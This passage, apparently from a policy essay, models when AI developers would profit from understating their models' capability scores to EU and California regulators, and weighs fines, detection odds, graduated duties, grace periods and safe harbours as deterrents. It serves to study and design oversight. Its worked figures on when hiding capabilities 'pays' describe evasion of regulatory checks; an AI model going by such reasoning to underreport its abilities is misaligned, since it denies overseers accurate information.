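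When the score is confidential, the chance of detection matters most. Honesty starts to pay when that chance reaches 25% in the EU and 40% in California. Raising California's maximum fine back to $10 million would increase the expected cost of understating performance only from $20.2 million to $22 million, still far below the gain. Doubling the chance of detection to 40% would increase the expected cost to $40.4 million, just enough to outweigh the gain.

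Nobody knows the real chance of detection, but corporate fraud offers a rough comparison. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American public companies come to light. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, because these companies then came under unusually close scrutiny. At a one-third chance, the expected cost in the example is €53 million in the EU and about $34 million in California, so the European rules would deter this developer but the Californian ones would not.

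That result depends on the reputational damage, R. If the public reacted as it apparently does to environmental offences, R could be close to zero. The EU would then need a 67% chance of detection to make honest reporting pay. In California, even certain detection would not be enough, because a $1 million fine is a fortieth of the gain. California could seek penalties for several violations, but it would need more than 40 of them.

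The example uses the same gain for the EU and California, but the gain would come from different sources. In the EU, a low score might keep the developer's model out of the systemic-risk class. In California, a low score can let the developer avoid safeguards that it promised for more dangerous models in its own framework, but the law still applies to the model because coverage depends on compute and revenue.

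Actual fines may also be well below the maximum, which the EU bases on the previous year's turnover. If the developer's sales tripled to €6 billion in a year, a €60 million fine would be 1% of its current turnover. But losing access to the European market would cost far more than a fine. If a quarter of the original €2 billion came from the EU, a six-month ban would cost the developer €250 million in sales.

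Large penalties don't deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught. Volkswagen's deception, for example, eventually cost it more than €30 billion. Some developers will report honestly for reasons the formula leaves out, such as their staff's principles or a wish to keep the regulator's trust.

### Reducing the motive to hide

Stricter duties at a threshold give developers more reason to stay below it. If the duties in the example cost €80 million instead of €40 million, the chance of detection needed to deter a confidential understatement would rise from 25% to 50% in the EU and from 40% to 79% in California. A legislator who adds duties without paying for more inspections may therefore get less honest reports.

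California's law adds another difficulty because it makes developers follow frameworks they write themselves. A company that promises an expensive safeguard for "High" risk models has a reason not to rate a model High. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on such a promise. Companies can also avoid the expense by promising less from the start.

Graduated duties would replace one large step with several small ones. Suppose the €40 million of duties in the example came in four steps of €10 million. Understating by one step would save €10 million, less than the expected cost of €32 million in the EU or $20.2 million in California. Understating by all four would save €40 million, but it would require reporting a much lower score, which a regulator is more likely to notice. If the chance of detection rose to 40% for such a large gap, understating would no longer pay in the EU or California.

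The regulator would have to define and defend four thresholds, and more models would be close to one of them. A model just above the first threshold would also have few safeguards, which is risky if the test missed some of its abilities. Graduated duties therefore suit general competence better than abilities such as weapons design, where a single release could do great harm.

Existing laws are partly graduated. The EU has two sets of duties, and California requires a simpler report from smaller frontier developers. A regulator could extend this approach by applying light duties very widely. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer also has little reason to understate what its system can do to avoid a duty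 that takes almost no effort to meet.

A 2019 reform also softened France's threshold. Most of the duties that begin at 50 employees now apply only once a firm has had at least that many for five consecutive years. Leading AI models rarely stay competitive for that long, so an AI regulator could offer a grace period of weeks or months at most, and only for duties that can safely wait.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from punishment if it meets certain conditions, such as promptly reporting its own mistake. The good-faith exception in the American state laws is a limited safe harbour. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission again if it learns that its earlier information was wrong, but Article 101 doesn't promise a lower fine for doing so. The Commission must take commitments under the code of practice into account when it sets a fine, which rewards companies for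 joining the code rather than for admitting errors.

Suppose the developer in the example has understated its score confidentially in the EU, and half of the €40 million gain is still to come. If it stays silent, it keeps the remaining €20 million but faces an expected cost of €32 million, a net loss of €12 million. Confessing and paying the full fine would cost €60 million, so it will stay silent. If the regulator waives the fine and confessing does little harm to the company's reputation, confessing becomes cheaper.

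The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy. It can waive the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, report and fix their own violations, but it may still recover the money they saved by breaking the rules. Recovering that money seems fair, but in this example taking back the full €20 million would again make confessing more expensive than staying silent. To avoid that, the regulator would have to recover less than €12 million or make detection more likely.

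A safe harbour could also tempt a developer to understate its system's capabilities now and correct the record when it suits. The regulator could prevent much of this by accepting only reports made before it asks any questions and within a few weeks of the developer discovering the mistake. It would also need the test logs to check when the developer discovered it.
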